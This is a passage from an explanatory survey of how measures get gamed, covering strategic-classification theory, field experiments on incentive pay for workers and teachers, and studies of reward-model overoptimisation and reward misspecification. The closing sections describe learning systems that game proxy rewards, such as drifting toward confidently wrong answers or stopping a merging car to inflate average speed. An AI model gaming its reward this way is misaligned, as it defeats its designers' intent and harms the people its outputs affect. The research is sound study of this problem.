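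Balanced weights work here because study raises both marks. To replace one unit of study, the student would need two thirds of a unit of cheating and two thirds of a unit of copying, which is more effort in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 per unit, two fifths of a unit of each would be enough, and the student could use the remaining fifth of a unit to raise the marks further. No monotone rule could then induce the student to study.

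Kleinberg and Raghavan generalise this into an exact condition. They define an action's substitutability, κ, as the least total effort, spent on any mix of actions, that matches or exceeds one unit of that action on every feature. It cannot exceed 1, because an action can always replace itself. Some monotone rule makes it optimal to put all effort into the action if and only if κ = 1. If the evaluator wants several actions, no combination of them may be replaceable with less total effort. In the original example, a rule could induce the student to cheat or to copy, but not to do both, because half a unit of each adds 1.5 to each mark, and three quarters of a unit of study does the same.

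If any monotone rule induces a particular division of effort, some weighted sum of the features also induces it, and an efficient algorithm can find the weights. Whether such weights exist does not depend on the person's budget or on the functions fᵢ, although the weights themselves do. If the evaluator has no particular division of effort in mind and wants the best one that a rule can induce, the problem may be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly.

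The result gives a reason to use several measures even when people can game each of them. If the teacher used only the test, the student would always cheat. In a similar example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, a restaurant can pay for false reviews or false visits, but better food raises both its rating and its number of customers. The evaluator, like the principal in the multitask models, still has to know what each action contributes. If a teacher believes that cheating and copying add 3, but a new tool has raised this to 5, the teacher will choose balanced weights and the student still won't study.

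*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions. It considers classifiers that people either pass or fail, and people who may not fully understand the rule or how the features affect one another. These people put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability, rather than maximising a score.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models people who face a classifier repeatedly and can be promoted or relegated. In a one-off version, nobody improves if a unit of improvement costs more than a unit of gaming (c₊ > c₋). With repetition, that conclusion holds only if the effective cost of improvement, (1 − βγ)c₊, exceeds c₋. Here β reflects how much people value the future, γ reflects how well an improvement lasts, and both are below 1. Suppose improvement costs 2 and gaming costs 1. A suitable classifier can induce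 improvement if βγ is 0.72, which lowers the effective cost to 0.56, but no classifier can if βγ is 0.4, which lowers it only to 1.2.

### When people differ in their ability to game

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a designer who wants accurate scores and isn't trying to motivate anyone. Each person has a quality q, which the data would show if the score didn't depend on them, and a gaming ability g. The score is wx plus a constant, where x is the person's data and w is the weight on that data. A higher weight makes gaming more rewarding, so x = q + wg.

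Suppose Ana has a quality of 1 and cannot game, while Ben has a quality of 0 and a gaming ability of 1. A naive designer collects data before anyone has a reason to game, finds that the data match quality perfectly, and sets w = 1. Ben then raises his data to 1 and gets the same score as Ana.

With any other weight w, Ana's data are still 1 and Ben's are w, so their scores differ by w(1 − w). The true difference is 1. A weight of 0.75 produces a difference of 0.19, and a weight of 0.5 produces 0.25, the largest for any weight between 0 and 1. Below 0.5, the difference shrinks again because the designer underuses the data. The designer should therefore respond half as strongly as the naive prediction suggests.

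Information is lost because Ana and Ben differ in gaming ability. If both had an ability of 1, their data at w = 1 would be 2 and 1, and the designer could subtract 1 from each score.

The best weight can instead exceed the naive one when the people who game are mostly of low quality and cannot game much. If Ben's gaming ability is only 0.25, a weight of 2 gives Ana data of 1 and Ben data of 0.5. Their scores are 2 and 1, and subtracting 1 from each gives their exact qualities. In the general model, Frankel and Kartik find that this happens only if quality and gaming ability are negatively correlated and gaming is small relative to the differences in quality.

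A designer who notices the gaming might collect new data, estimate the weight again and repeat this until it stops changing. Frankel and Kartik show that the resulting weight is still too high. In their numerical example, quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the designer sets the constant so that scores are right on average, the average squared error for a weight w is (1 − w)² + w⁴.

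| Rule | Weight w | Average squared error | Weight that new data would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Repeated re-estimation | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Best | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

At a weight of 0.68, the designer makes the best possible use of the data that people produce in response to that weight. With a slightly lower weight, the designer uses the data almost as well, while people game the rule less and the data becomes more informative. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the error from poor data by 0.06 and adds 0.03 of error from underusing the data.

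To keep this gain, the designer has to resist the temptation to raise the weight. At 0.59, new data would suggest a weight of 0.74, and people who expect the designer to adopt it will go on gaming. Competition makes restraint harder, because a bank that underuses credit data loses business to banks that do not. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) finds a similar problem for someone choosing the precision of a screening test. If she can commit publicly to a level before people respond, she chooses the one that serves her best overall. If she chooses privately and precision costs nothing, she inevitably ends up worse off.

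Ball shows how a scoring company can partly replace this commitment. In his model, the company observes several features and gives a lender only the score. To discourage gaming, the best linear score gives some features less weight than a regression on the resulting data would. It gives others more weight so that the lender can still take the score at face value. Other things equal, it underweights a feature more if people differ more in their ability to game it. The lender would want to change the weights if it saw the features, but it cannot work them out from the score. With only one feature, the company does not help, because any linear score that uses the feature also reveals it. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues tested a rule that accounts for manipulation.

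New tools can change everyone's gaming ability at once. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a tool that adds the same amount to everyone's ability does not reduce accuracy, but one that doubles everyone's ability also doubles the differences between people. In the population above, this doubling lowers the best weight from 0.59 to 0.42. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) similarly distinguishes a common improvement in manipulation, which makes a given requirement easier to meet, from wider differences in ability, which change what employers can infer about an applicant who meets it.

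### Providers who choose whom to treat

Hospitals can improve their results by choosing which patients to treat. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) models a hospital that knows how each type of patient would fare with and without treatment, and treats whichever patients maximise its metric. A regulator chooses the metric and sees outcomes only for treated patients. Regret is again the shortfall from the best available policy, here measured in total welfare.

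Suppose that a hospital has 100 patients of each of three types.

| Condition | Survivors without treatment | Survivors with treatment | Lives saved by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 99 | 97 | −2 |
| Moderate | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Severe | 20 | 50 | 30 |

Health departments have often published the average outcome among treated patients. A hospital that maximises this average treats only the mild cases. It reports a survival rate of 97 per cent, but two more patients die than if it had treated no one. Treating the other two groups instead would have saved 40 lives, so the regret is 42 lives.

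The regulator can first subtract an estimate of how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. This rewards the hospital for the average effect on the patients it treats, so it now treats only severe cases, because adding the moderate ones would lower its average gain from 30 points to 20. The regret falls to 10 lives. In general, the regret under this rule cannot exceed the largest gain that treatment could achieve, because the hospital no longer treats anyone whom treatment harms. If the regulator also rewards the total gain instead of the average, the hospital treats both groups that benefit, and the regret is zero.

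Wang and colleagues prove that regret can be arbitrarily large with the published average. Their proof requires that outcomes without treatment have no limit. When the outcome is survival, regret cannot exceed one life per patient, but the policy can still be worse than treating nobody.

The zero-regret result requires the regulator's estimate of untreated outcomes to be right on average for every type of patient the hospital can distinguish. Suppose the regulator cannot tell patients apart and predicts 70 per cent survival without treatment for all of them, but the hospital can tell that half have a 90 per cent chance and half a 50 per cent chance. With treatment, the chances are 85 and 65 per cent. The hospital earns 15 points for treating the first half, whom it harms, and loses 5 points for treating the second half, whom it would help. Wang and colleagues show that average regret is at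 most twice the average gap between the regulator's prediction and the hospital's. Here the gap is 20 points, so the limit is 40, and the actual regret is 10 points per patient.

They also simulated the metrics with a model fitted to data on 7,264 stroke patients, comparing heparin plus aspirin with aspirin alone. With full information, rewarding the total effect raised the average outcome by 0.025 on a scale from −4 to 3. Rewarding the average treated outcome produced almost no gain because the provider treated hardly anyone. But when the regulator had no information about individual patients, rewarding the total effect did worse than rewarding the average treated outcome, lowering the average outcome by 0.049. The loss grew to 0.064 when the regulator knew only their age and sex.

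Ranking hospitals by total effect also favours those with more patients or with patients who are easier to help. Wang and colleagues correct for this by reweighting each hospital's patients to match a common reference population. If every weight is positive and the hospital has no private information, the reweighting does not change which patients the hospital should treat to maximise its score.

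### A weaker rule or a different one

The three models recommend different changes because they make different assumptions about gaming.

| Model | What the designer needs to know | Effect of gaming | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Raghavan | How much each action contributes to each feature | Takes effort away from improvement | Different weights |
| Frankel and Kartik | How quality and gaming ability vary together | Obscures quality and produces nothing useful | Usually a lower weight |
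| Wang and colleagues | How patients would fare without treatment | Changes who receives treatment, sometimes harmfully | A different measure |

Halving every weight in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model changes nothing, and the same is true of halving a learning system's reward function or the hospital's metric. Weaker incentives do help in Frankel and Kartik's model, because gaming has a downside for the people who do it.

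Frankel and Kartik's advice also depends on their assumption that gaming is pure waste. But the ability to prepare for tests, for instance, may predict how well a student will do in later courses. In their example population, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the designer wants to predict, the best weight is higher than the one that repeated re-estimation reaches. A designer who values the effort itself may also want a higher weight, while one who cares about the burden that gaming puts on people should choose a lower one.

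Gaming can help a designer make the right decision. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies a firm whose applicants can improve or manipulate their features. The firm would benefit from accepting some qualified applicants whose features are too weak for it to select them. If it anticipates both improvement and manipulation, it can give unqualified applicants a reason to improve while still letting these qualified applicants gain acceptance by manipulating their features.

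## Field experiments on people paid or scored by a measure

To test whether a reward draws effort away from unrewarded work, researchers have to measure the unrewarded work without changing how people do it. People who know they are being checked may take care even if they aren't paid to. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, a study in Chinese factories, by hiring inspectors to check the goods in secret.

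### Quantity and quality in factories

The experiment involved 126 workers at five firms in Fujian province between 2009 and 2012. They packed clocks and alarm devices, wedged components into clock modules or did similar simple jobs. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5 per cent of the goods for defects and did not record who had made them.

After a baseline period of three to eight hours, every worker spent one round with a bonus and one without, in random order. A round usually lasted a day. The bonus paid a fixed amount for each unit above an hourly target, set on average 24 per cent above baseline output, and added about 40 per cent to base pay. In the round without a bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Comparing the two rounds separates the effect of the money from that of attention.

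Output was 25.6 per cent above the baseline with the bonus and 9.4 per cent above it with the letter alone. The defect rate, measured as a share of all possible mistakes, was 0.9 per cent in the baseline period, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus. Comparing each worker with himself or herself, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72.4 per cent relative to the letter. They used logarithms for this estimate and added a tiny constant to every hourly record, because a quarter of the records contained no defects and zero has no logarithm. They report that the constant's size did not affect their results. The simple averages give a smaller increase of about a third, with a p-value of 0.06.

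Output net of defects still rose. On the simple averages, a worker who made 100 units with the letter would make about 116 with the bonus. If each unit can have only one defect, defects would rise from 1.2 to 1.9. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the change would then do net harm only if each defect cost the firm more than 25 extra units are worth. If each unit can have five different defects, that threshold falls to about 5 units. Hong and colleagues did not measure what defects cost the firms, so the experiment is good evidence that a reward moves effort away from unrewarded work, but not that the firms were worse off.

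The effect depended on how the workers were normally paid. Among those on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 per cent and the defect rate by 97 per cent. Among those already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7 per cent and the defect rate did not change significantly. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report the same contrast in the published version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* and suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limits. Because the bonus barely changed these workers' speed, their steady quality doesn't show that speed and care were unrelated. The contrast is also less secure than the main result because workers were not randomly assigned to a type of pay, and it compares three firms with two others.

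Earlier studies had mostly found weak trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues think this is because the principal could usually see the unrewarded work. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories used tasks where managers could observe quality, and quality did not fall when workers received a bonus for quantity. In another experiment, an economics journal paid referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, did not get worse. Only their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter.

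### Teachers paid for test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example of multitasking was a teacher, and two large randomised trials have tested incentives for teachers. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial in 100 primary schools in western Kenya. A charity chose 50 of them at random for a two-year scheme in which teachers won prizes such as suits or tea sets if their school did well on the district exams or improved on its earlier results. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial in 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 of them, each teacher could earn a cash bonus based on their own pupils' gains in mathematics and language. In another 100, all teachers received a bonus based on the school's average gain.

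Test results in both trials are in standard deviations. A gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Prizes worth 21–43% of a month's salary, won by 24 of the 50 schools | Cash averaging about 3% of annual salary |
| Rewarded outcomes in year 2 | +0.22 on the prize formula | +0.27 in mathematics, +0.17 in language |
| Unrewarded outcomes | No clear gain on a separate exam; same dropout rate | Higher scores in science and social studies |
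| Teacher attendance | No clear change | Not the main source of the gains |

Glewwe and colleagues conclude that about two thirds of the improvement in Kenya came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. To stop schools from keeping weak pupils away, the charity had given absent pupils low marks: zero in English and 15 out of 100 in each of six other subjects, or about 13 on average. Pupils who took the exam averaged 38, so persuading one more pupil to take it raised that pupil's contribution by about 25 marks, or 2.06 standard deviations. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which added 0.07 × 2.06 = 0.14 standard deviations to the school's average on the prize formula. Better marks among those who sat the exam added another 0.08.

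According to their headmasters, teachers also offered more exam-preparation sessions. They did not set more homework or miss fewer days, and were absent about a fifth of the time. In the second year the charity gave its own exam, in which pupils had to answer most questions in their own words. The estimated effect on that exam was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.06. Pupils in the prize schools did better on its four difficult multiple-choice questions, which fits with coaching in exam technique. The gain on the prize formula disappeared the year after the scheme ended.

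These results are evidence of a narrow response, part of it gaming, but not of effort substitution, because Glewwe and colleagues found no decline in the outcomes that the prizes did not reward. They also could not rule out a moderate improvement in pupils' wider learning, since the effects on the two exams did not differ statistically significantly. In a survey, 75 per cent of teachers said that they had set more homework because of the scheme, but pupils' reports showed no difference from the comparison schools.

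The Indian trial had more safeguards against gaming. In the first year, teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of average improvement above 5. A teacher whose pupils gained 12 points received 3,500 rupees, a little under half a month's salary. Every pupil's gain counted equally, so teachers had no threshold to aim for. A pupil who took the first test but missed the final one counted as having made no progress. Outside teams ran the tests, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers under supervision. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no difference in the share of pupils who missed the final tests.

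They also tested pupils in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. A drop in these scores would have suggested effort substitution, but pupils in the bonus schools did significantly better than the others. Social Programs That Work, which reviews evidence on social policies, puts the gains at 0.19 standard deviations in science and 0.22 in social studies. The tests also included "conceptual" questions, which asked about familiar material in an unfamiliar way. In the working paper version of *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009) report gains on both these and textbook-style questions, and take this as a sign that pupils had learned more. Glewwe and colleagues caution that some of the questions were multiple choice, so practice in taking tests could have helped even in subjects without a bonus.

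Muralidharan and Sundararaman had reasons to expect a good result even if drilling for tests competed with better teaching. An earlier survey had found a quarter of Indian teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. Where teachers do little without a bonus, a bonus can raise learning even if it shifts some of their effort to drilling, provided drilling is not much less useful than ordinary teaching. Suppose a teacher gives two hours of good lessons without a bonus, but one hour of good lessons and three of drill with it. Learning rises from the equivalent of 2 hours of good lessons to 3.4 if an hour of drill teaches 0.8 times as much as an hour of good lessons, but falls to 1.6 if it teaches only 0.2 times as much. In the trial, the gains came mainly from teachers doing more while at school, rather than from better attendance.

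The form of the reward mattered too. After two years, average scores in the rewarded subjects were 0.28 standard deviations higher in schools with individual bonuses and 0.15 higher in schools with group bonuses, and the difference between the two was significant at the 10 per cent level. But Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on pupils' learning.

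Teachers can also raise scores by cheating. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating in Chicago's public schools with an algorithm that combined unexpected swings in a class's scores with suspicious patterns in its answers. For example, if many pupils in one class give the same correct answers to a run of difficult questions, somebody may have filled them in. The data were Iowa Test scores for pupils in grades 3 to 7 (NBER's research summary, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*). Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary-school classrooms each year.

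They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The evidence is observational, because nobody assigned those incentives at random, and the algorithm infers cheating from answer sheets. It does show a form of gaming that takes no teaching time, since teachers can change answers after the test. The school still loses an accurate measure of what its pupils know.

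### A score computed from phone use

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a later experiment in Kenya in which an algorithm set the rewards. Lenders in the region already use phone records to decide how much people can borrow. Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from making loans, so they built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones and paid them according to what the algorithm inferred about them. A participant might be told, for example, that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars) in a week if the app guessed that they had a high income.

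Such a reward encourages pure gaming, because making more calls may raise the score but does not raise the caller's income. The researchers had already surveyed income and other characteristics, so they could measure how far the score was from the survey answer it was supposed to predict.

They began by estimating how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one action, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more. Calls were harder to change than texts, and most kinds of incoming messages were harder to change than outgoing ones. The estimates imply that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could manipulate the data 2.5 times as easily as someone at the 10th. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this kind of variation makes scores less informative.

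An ordinary linear rule chooses weights β to predict a characteristic y from phone behaviour x, which it treats as fixed. The manipulation-resistant rule assumes that people will respond to the weights, so that their behaviour becomes x + C⁻¹β, where C contains the costs of changing each behaviour. It then chooses the weights that minimise the average of

(y − β₀ − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²,

where β₀ is a constant. Both rules also include a penalty that favours simple formulas, and each used only three behaviours so that participants could understand it.

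In the ordinary rule for income, each outgoing text lowers the payment by 0.395 cents. Given the estimated manipulation cost of 0.035, this gives people a reason to send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week. The resistant rule reduces the weight to 0.107 cents, which cuts the expected response to about 3 texts. It lowers the weight on outgoing calls only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.54 cents, because calls cost more to manipulate. It also replaces incoming texts with evening texts.

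Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned people to one rule or the other, and either hid the weights or showed them along with a calculator. The table gives the root mean squared error of the payments, a measure of typical error that counts large errors more heavily.

| | Ordinary rule | Resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, weights hidden | $3.24 | $3.23 |
| Income, weights shown | $3.87 | $3.66 |
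| All three characteristics, weights hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| All three characteristics, weights shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The three characteristics were income, intelligence test score and overall phone activity. Showing people the weights increased the ordinary rule's error by 23 per cent and the resistant rule's by 13 per cent. With the weights visible, the resistant rule's error was 13 per cent lower than the ordinary rule's. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that the resistant rule's error with visible weights was no more than 8 per cent higher than the ordinary rule's with hidden weights.

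The pooled comparison with visible weights uses 252 person-weeks for the ordinary rule and 216 for the resistant one. The comparison for income alone uses only 91 and 74, so its smaller difference is weak evidence. A rule based on three phone behaviours also explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income. People who saw the weights for income made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, as the rule encouraged, but neither change was statistically clear. When the weights were hidden, people tended to guess wrong, making fewer calls and sending more texts.

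The method needs estimates of how difficult each kind of manipulation is, and few organisations could run a similar experiment. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their predictions had a 0.75 correlation with the experimental estimates of difficulty, although the participants thought manipulation was easier than it was. An organisation could use such guesses to decide which behaviours deserve less weight, but it would tend to reduce some weights too much.

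### Why unrewarded work suffered in some cases

Spare capacity alone cannot explain these results. Teachers in both countries missed many days of work, but the reward clearly improved learning beyond the test only in India. The flat-wage workers in China could also have produced more, and the quality of their work fell the most. A reward may lead people with spare time to use it, but they can still choose the easiest way to earn the reward.

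The rewards in Kenya and India were also similar in size. The Kenyan prizes were worth about 2 to 4 per cent of a winning teacher's annual salary, and the average Indian bonus was about 3 per cent. The Chinese bonus was much larger relative to pay while it lasted, which may help explain why workers changed their behaviour so much. However, none of the experiments varied the size of the reward while keeping the work the same.

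Ease of gaming better explains the difference between the two teacher trials. Kenyan schools could raise their average on the prize formula by getting more pupils to sit the exam, and almost all of the questions were multiple choice, which suited coaching. The Indian formula rewarded improvement, and multiple-choice questions made up between 22 and 43 per cent of each test. But the schemes also differed in other ways. The Kenyan prizes went to whole schools and were explicitly temporary, while half of the Indian bonus schools rewarded teachers individually and all of them expected the programme to continue if the government supported it. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a permanent scheme might have given Kenyan teachers more reason to invest in long-term learning.

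It probably also matters whether tasks are substitutes or complements. A factory worker who spends time checking a label has less time to pack the next clock. In an Indian primary school, one teacher usually teaches a class every subject, and a child who reads better can also learn more from a science book. This could plausibly explain the gains in science even if teachers taught no extra science, but the trial did not separate the effect of better reading from that of more effort in the other subjects or practice in taking tests.

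The clearest practical difference between the studies is whether anyone could see the unrewarded work. Chinese workers let quality fall when defects could not be traced to them, while earlier studies found little or no loss where managers or editors could tell who had done the work. Hong and colleagues therefore advise employers who cannot pay for every part of a job to observe the unpaid parts, and perhaps to publish what they find.

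### How far the findings apply to software

The results apply most directly to people whom software scores. A loan applicant who learns which phone habits raise a credit limit is much like a participant in the Kenyan phone experiment, but has more money at stake and longer to learn. The extra time may matter substantially. In the teacher trial in Kenya, the effect on the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, after teachers had seen how the prizes worked. A test that lasts a few weeks could underestimate the gaming that would occur under a permanent rule.

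These experiments support less of the argument when the agent is a learning system trained on a proxy. They confirm that an agent may respond narrowly to a reward, but how much effort people shift between tasks depends on their fatigue, attention and skill. Researchers can't use the factory workers' trade-off between speed and defects to estimate, say, the trade-off between length and accuracy in a program's answers, so they have to measure that in the program itself.

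Observing people's work protects its quality even when quality isn't rewarded, because people worry about their reputation or future employment. Recording a program's errors does not affect its training unless the designer includes them in the reward or uses them to decide which version to keep. Programs also lack the scruples that may have kept some Chicago teachers from cheating.

The Indian result shows that unrewarded tasks do not always suffer. A network that uses the same parameters for several tasks may also get better at one while it trains on another, much as better reading may have helped pupils in science. The designer can test for this by comparing the trained system with one that never received the reward, using only unrewarded tasks, as Muralidharan and Sundararaman did with science and social studies.

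## Experiments on learning systems trained on proxies

When researchers train a learning system on a proxy and score it on the intended objective, a poor result may mean that further optimisation has stopped improving the intended objective, that a quality the proxy omits has got worse, or that the system has moved a limited resource from one task to another, which is effort substitution in the multitask model. A falling score on the intended objective does not by itself establish effort substitution, because a system can also do worse by producing unusual outputs that the proxy overrates.

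### Overoptimising a reward model

Developers often train a chat system by asking people which of two answers they prefer, training a reward model to predict these choices, and then training the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Overoptimisation occurs when this last step continues after the answers have started to get worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, because asking people to judge the answers at every stage would be expensive. They treated this model's score, the "gold" score, as the true objective and used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies.

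Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and used its square root, d, as the distance. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The change in the gold score followed these curves:

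- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks one unit above its starting value at d = 2, which corresponds to selecting the answer with the highest proxy score from about 150. It returns to its starting value at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. Halving β doubles the maximum gain and moves the peak to d = 4.

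Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different curves, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. Their β fell roughly with the logarithm of their size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came entirely from the smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not improve them.

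The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started with a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Penalising the divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

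These experiments show that optimizing a proxy can stop helping and then do harm. Because the gold score is a single number, they do not show which qualities of the answers got worse. They also do not show whether any resource moved between tasks. The gold score, which stood in for the true objective, came from a model with the same architecture as the proxies. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate confident answers, their shared error counts as success in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up also cannot capture the gap between the labels and what people want.

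The best amount of optimisation for a reward model trained on 90,000 comparisons may be too much for one trained on 5,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore treats the allowed divergence K as a choice that depends on the number of comparisons M.

### Why the true objective turns down

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose a proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. The proxy then overstates the improvement, but selecting answers with higher proxy scores still raises the gold score by half a point for each point on the proxy, however far the selection goes. Gao and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

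Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that differ from those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation can then produce answers so long that the rule no longer holds. In other experiments, they saw optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

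*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature, and gives an example in which optimisation lowers acceptability even though the reward looked predictive in training. A slightly larger example shows how acceptability can rise before it falls. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are clear, and people would accept 90 per cent of those. Another 39 per cent are muddled, of which people would accept 30 per cent. The last 1 per cent are confident but usually wrong, of which people would accept only 10 per cent. The reward model scores clear answers at 0.6, muddled ones at 0.3 and confidently wrong ones at 0.7.

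Across the original answers, the score correlates at 0.94 with the chance that people would accept the answer. Training on the score with a divergence penalty of weight λ multiplies the frequency of each answer by e^(score/λ), so 1/λ measures the optimisation pressure.

| Pressure, 1/λ | Average score | Confidently wrong answers | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 1% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 4% | 85% |
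| 20 | 0.61 | 11% | 81% |
| 40 | 0.65 | 48% | 52% |
| 60 | 0.69 | 87% | 20% |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces muddled answers with clear ones. Once few muddled answers remain, the score can rise further only if confidently wrong answers replace clear ones. The reward model scores confidently wrong answers too highly, but they were so rare at the start that this error barely affected its accuracy.

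Optimising a proxy can also fail through a mechanism that does not require unfamiliar outputs. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent moves from one corner to another. They drew true rewards at random and made proxies by mixing each true reward with a second random one. As they increased the optimisation pressure, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. That figure counts small declines as well as large ones and depends on the mix of environments, so it does not estimate how often real proxies fail.

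Their explanation is geometric. As in Skalse and colleagues' proof, expected reward depends on how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and the frequencies for all possible policies form a shape with flat sides. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a side, then continues along that side. The true reward can fall after this change of direction.

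Suppose a cleaning robot has ten minutes and initially spends two in the kitchen, two in the bedroom and six idle. The true value of a minute is 1 in the kitchen and 2 in the bedroom, but the proxy swaps these values.

| | Minutes in kitchen | Minutes in bedroom | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| No idle time left | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Highest proxy reward | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

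While the robot has idle time, training increases the time it spends in both rooms, and the true reward more than doubles. After that, the robot can spend more time in the kitchen only by spending less in the bedroom. This lowers the true reward only because a minute in the bedroom is worth more. If the true reward were 1.5 per minute in the kitchen and 1 in the bedroom, the same final step would raise it from 13 to 15.

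The decline in the robot example is effort substitution. Time also moves between situations in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but this is built into the setup, because the frequencies always add up to the same total. The experiments show that such movement often lowers a randomly chosen true reward, but they don't show that a trained language model has a similar fixed budget.

As in the distortion model, the risk depends on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a designer who knows this angle is at most θ can avoid any decline in the true reward by stopping training once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum. The angle in the robot example is 37 degrees, so training stops when the rate of gain falls below 60 per cent of its maximum. The rate drops to 32 per cent once the robot has no idle time left,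 so training stops there, at the highest true reward on the robot's path.

The rule guards against a decline under every true reward within the angle, so it can stop earlier than necessary. A designer who allowed for 37 degrees when the rooms were really worth 1.5 and 1 would stop at the same point and give up 2 units out of 15. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The designer also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, because the rule no longer rules out a decline if that limit is set too low.

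### More capable agents

A more capable agent may be better at finding flaws in a proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxies. Some gave the right qualities the wrong weights, others measured the wrong quality, and one covered only part of the road. They trained neural networks whose sizes varied by factors of 100 to 10,000.

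With five of the nine proxies, larger networks achieved a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. In one traffic simulation, for example, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road so that the other cars could keep moving.

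A hypothetical example shows why the proxy rewards this. If 20 cars all drive at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If one car stops and the other 19 drive at 30, the average rises to 28.5, but the stopped car never arrives. The agent has raised the measured average by taking road space from one driver and giving it to the rest. The limited resource reallocated in the simulation is therefore road space, rather than the network's capacity or attention, and an unmeasured quality also gets worse.

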